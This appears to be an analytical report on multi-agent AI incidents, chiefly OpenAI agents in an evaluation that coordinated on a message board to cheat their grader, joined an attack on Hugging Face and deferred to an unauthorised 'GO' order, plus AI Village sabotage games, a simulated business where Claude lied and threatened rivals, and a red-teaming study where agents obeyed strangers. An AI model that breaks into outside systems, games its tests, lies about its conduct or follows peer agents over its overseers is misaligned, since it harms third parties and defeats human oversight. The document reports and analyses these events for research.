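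Each agent had its own task, and many could not be solved by permitted means. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and anything one of them learned could help the rest. But some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, or produced results only after that agent had shut down.

One coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and talked them into these experiments. One volunteer agreed to a test that might crash it and promised to report back but never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

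Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but decided that fairness required it to run the experiment. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

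They report "a number of cases" of such sacrifices but give no total. They also left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to notice. Not every agent studied was willing to make such a sacrifice. The agent that first proposed a particular kind of experiment dropped its own ambitious version minutes before submitting its answer. It put the chance that the experiment would help at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%.

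Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and expected the grader to disqualify them for it. But OpenAI's grader did not check how they got the answer. They could have passed by submitting it, so their sacrifice could have lost them a pass.

Self-interest still doesn't explain why these agents volunteered, because they would have shut down before any benefit arrived. In the volunteer's dilemma, whoever acts also gets the benefit. An agent that cared only about its own task would have refused, even with very little to lose.

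i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may give in to pressure because their makers trained them to be agreeable. They may have picked up ideas of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded them for the success of a group. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* favours the last explanation, because an agent that had learned only to seek its own reward should do the opposite. The recruiters' persistence fits the first explanation well, but all three remain hypotheses.

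For personal delegates, the cause matters less than the fact that the agents gave up their assigned work. A delegate that did the same would sacrifice its principal's interests, and might stay in a bloc even during a war that hurt its principal. That would make large blocs more cohesive and harder for people to leave.

### Pledge, imitation and deference

During the same evaluation, about 700 agents joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and some cited their peers' conduct as a reason. This looks like a war spreading through an alliance, but agents can join a conflict for quite different reasons:

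| Reason for joining | What the agent responds to | What might keep it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledge | It has promised to help an ally | Terms that do not cover this conflict |
| Imitation | Other agents are already fighting | Not seeing them, or seeing others refuse |
| Deference | A coordinator tells it to fight | Checking whether the coordinator has any authority |

An agent can be drawn into a fight by chain-ganging, in the strict sense, only if it has made a pledge to an ally whose defeat would endanger it. An agent that imitates others might join even if the fighters needed no help, and one that defers to others might join without knowing who was fighting.

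There is almost no evidence of chain-ganging in this case. Wijk and colleagues found very few explicit exchanges of favours. In one, two agents agreed to look after each other's work if either crashed, which is the closest thing to a defence pact in their account. The agent that decided to honour its promise to run an experiment was also keeping a commitment, as chain-ganging states do, but those states fight to survive, whereas this agent was deciding to end its own run.

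The evidence for imitation is stronger but hard to interpret. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined. However, they all heard about the same opportunity within a few hours, so many would probably have joined without copying each other.

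Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about or reach the system that scored their tasks | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Help peers or the group, or return a favour | 21 |

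These figures show that nearly all the agents hoped to gain something for their own task. Among Vasquez's models of how the First World War spread, this looks more like opportunity than alliance. The figures don't measure how common imitation was, because it was not one of the categories.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest single example of deference. An agent paused because it thought it should not harm an outside company's systems. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues also found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

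*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrating agent. Developers may well train AI delegates in the same way, since many people will want a delegate that can manage a team of helpers.

Training agents to resist one another has risks too. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude this way, it lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training and some business training out of a later model. A delegate that never takes orders from strangers might therefore be more likely to start conflicts.

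Agents' reasons for joining a war also affect how it spreads. In the simple model, R depends on how many allies each participant has. When agents imitate each other, it depends on how many can see the fighting. If 10,000 agents read a message board, and each new participant gives every reader a one in 5,000 chance of joining, R starts at 2 even if nobody has allies. When agents defer to a coordinator whose orders reach 1,000 of them, 600 could join at once if 60% obey, but the war would spread no further if none of those 600 gave orders. More careful pledges would not prevent either kind of spread.

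Agents could at least check who sent an order. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents on the message board began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed for this, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature would show who gave an order but not whether that agent had the right to give it.

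### When a group behaves worse than its members

Anderson concludes from these events that a group of agents can behave worse than its members would individually. The clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents, so the campaign could do harm even if no agent recognised that it was harmful.

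In the OpenAI case, Anderson suggests that contact among the agents may have made each of them behave worse. Or the group as a whole may have acted worse than any member would have alone.

Part of the apparent effect may come from which agents joined the group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. If 6% of agents cheat when alone, and only those agents find the board, every agent on the board will be a cheater even if none has influenced another.

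The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked for consent before emailing an outsider, another vetoed the idea, and the first obeyed. OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part in the attack, and some that tried to stop a transfer of private data. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts, they found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, and none of them did. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and the checks between them were weak, whereas Zuckerberg expects different agents to check one another.

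Anderson also describes a smaller case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson's short description does not show whether the instances were imitating one another, deferring to one another or just using whatever they found.

Anderson speculates that groups like these will have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent that can't reach its goal alone has the most reason to recruit others. If this applied to delegates, the coalitions that recruited hardest might have the most dangerous plans. Anderson admits the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's agents never aimed at much more than passing their tests.

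### Everyday cooperation in the AI Village

Agents also work together outside hacking tests. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, agents from several developers share a group chat and spend one to three weeks at a time on a common goal, such as raising money for charity. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day.

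The outside observer Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, compares it to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Much of the trouble there comes from agents agreeing too much. When they planned a scavenger hunt for humans, they praised and added to one another's ideas, and within five minutes had an unworkable plan with time capsules buried on several continents. Agents also often imitate one another when there is nothing to fight about. Once one announces that it is finishing for the day, others tend to stop too.

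The episodes in the Village most relevant to alliances are disputes about blame. In one game, the agents wrote software together while any of them might secretly be a saboteur. A DeepSeek model wrongly decided that the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code hid a message, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced logs with the exact times, but Sonnet kept denying it, and some other agents began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

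If A and B disputed who had struck first, C and D would need to trust a reliable log more than a confident denial. The Village's agents had such a log but lost confidence in it. They also mistakenly voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure, and they let the vote stand even after a human administrator explained what had happened. One of them recorded the failure in its memory as a false excuse.

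### Agents with different owners

These cases are a small and biased sample. Investigators looked closely at OpenAI's agents because something had gone badly wrong, whereas agents that do their work separately and then stop don't get long reports. The 1,200 agents that used the message board were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched. OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards. It later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this kind of test.

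Another, more basic difference from personal delegates is that these agents were nearly all copies of one model, worked for one company and had the same goal. One agent's success took nothing away from another, so they had good reason to pool their efforts and little reason to fight. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of how a bloc might hold together than of whether rival blocs would keep the peace.

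*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is a closer comparison. It describes six agents, built on two different models, that each had an owner, an email account and a place on a shared chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. To protect a stranger's secret, one agent disabled the email it was supposed to use for its owner.

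If delegates were this easy to persuade, A might be able to bring C into a war just by asking, without an alliance. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Humans also started most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely acted on their own even when told to. Five months later, OpenAI's agents organised themselves without human prompting, though most were stuck on tasks they could not solve.
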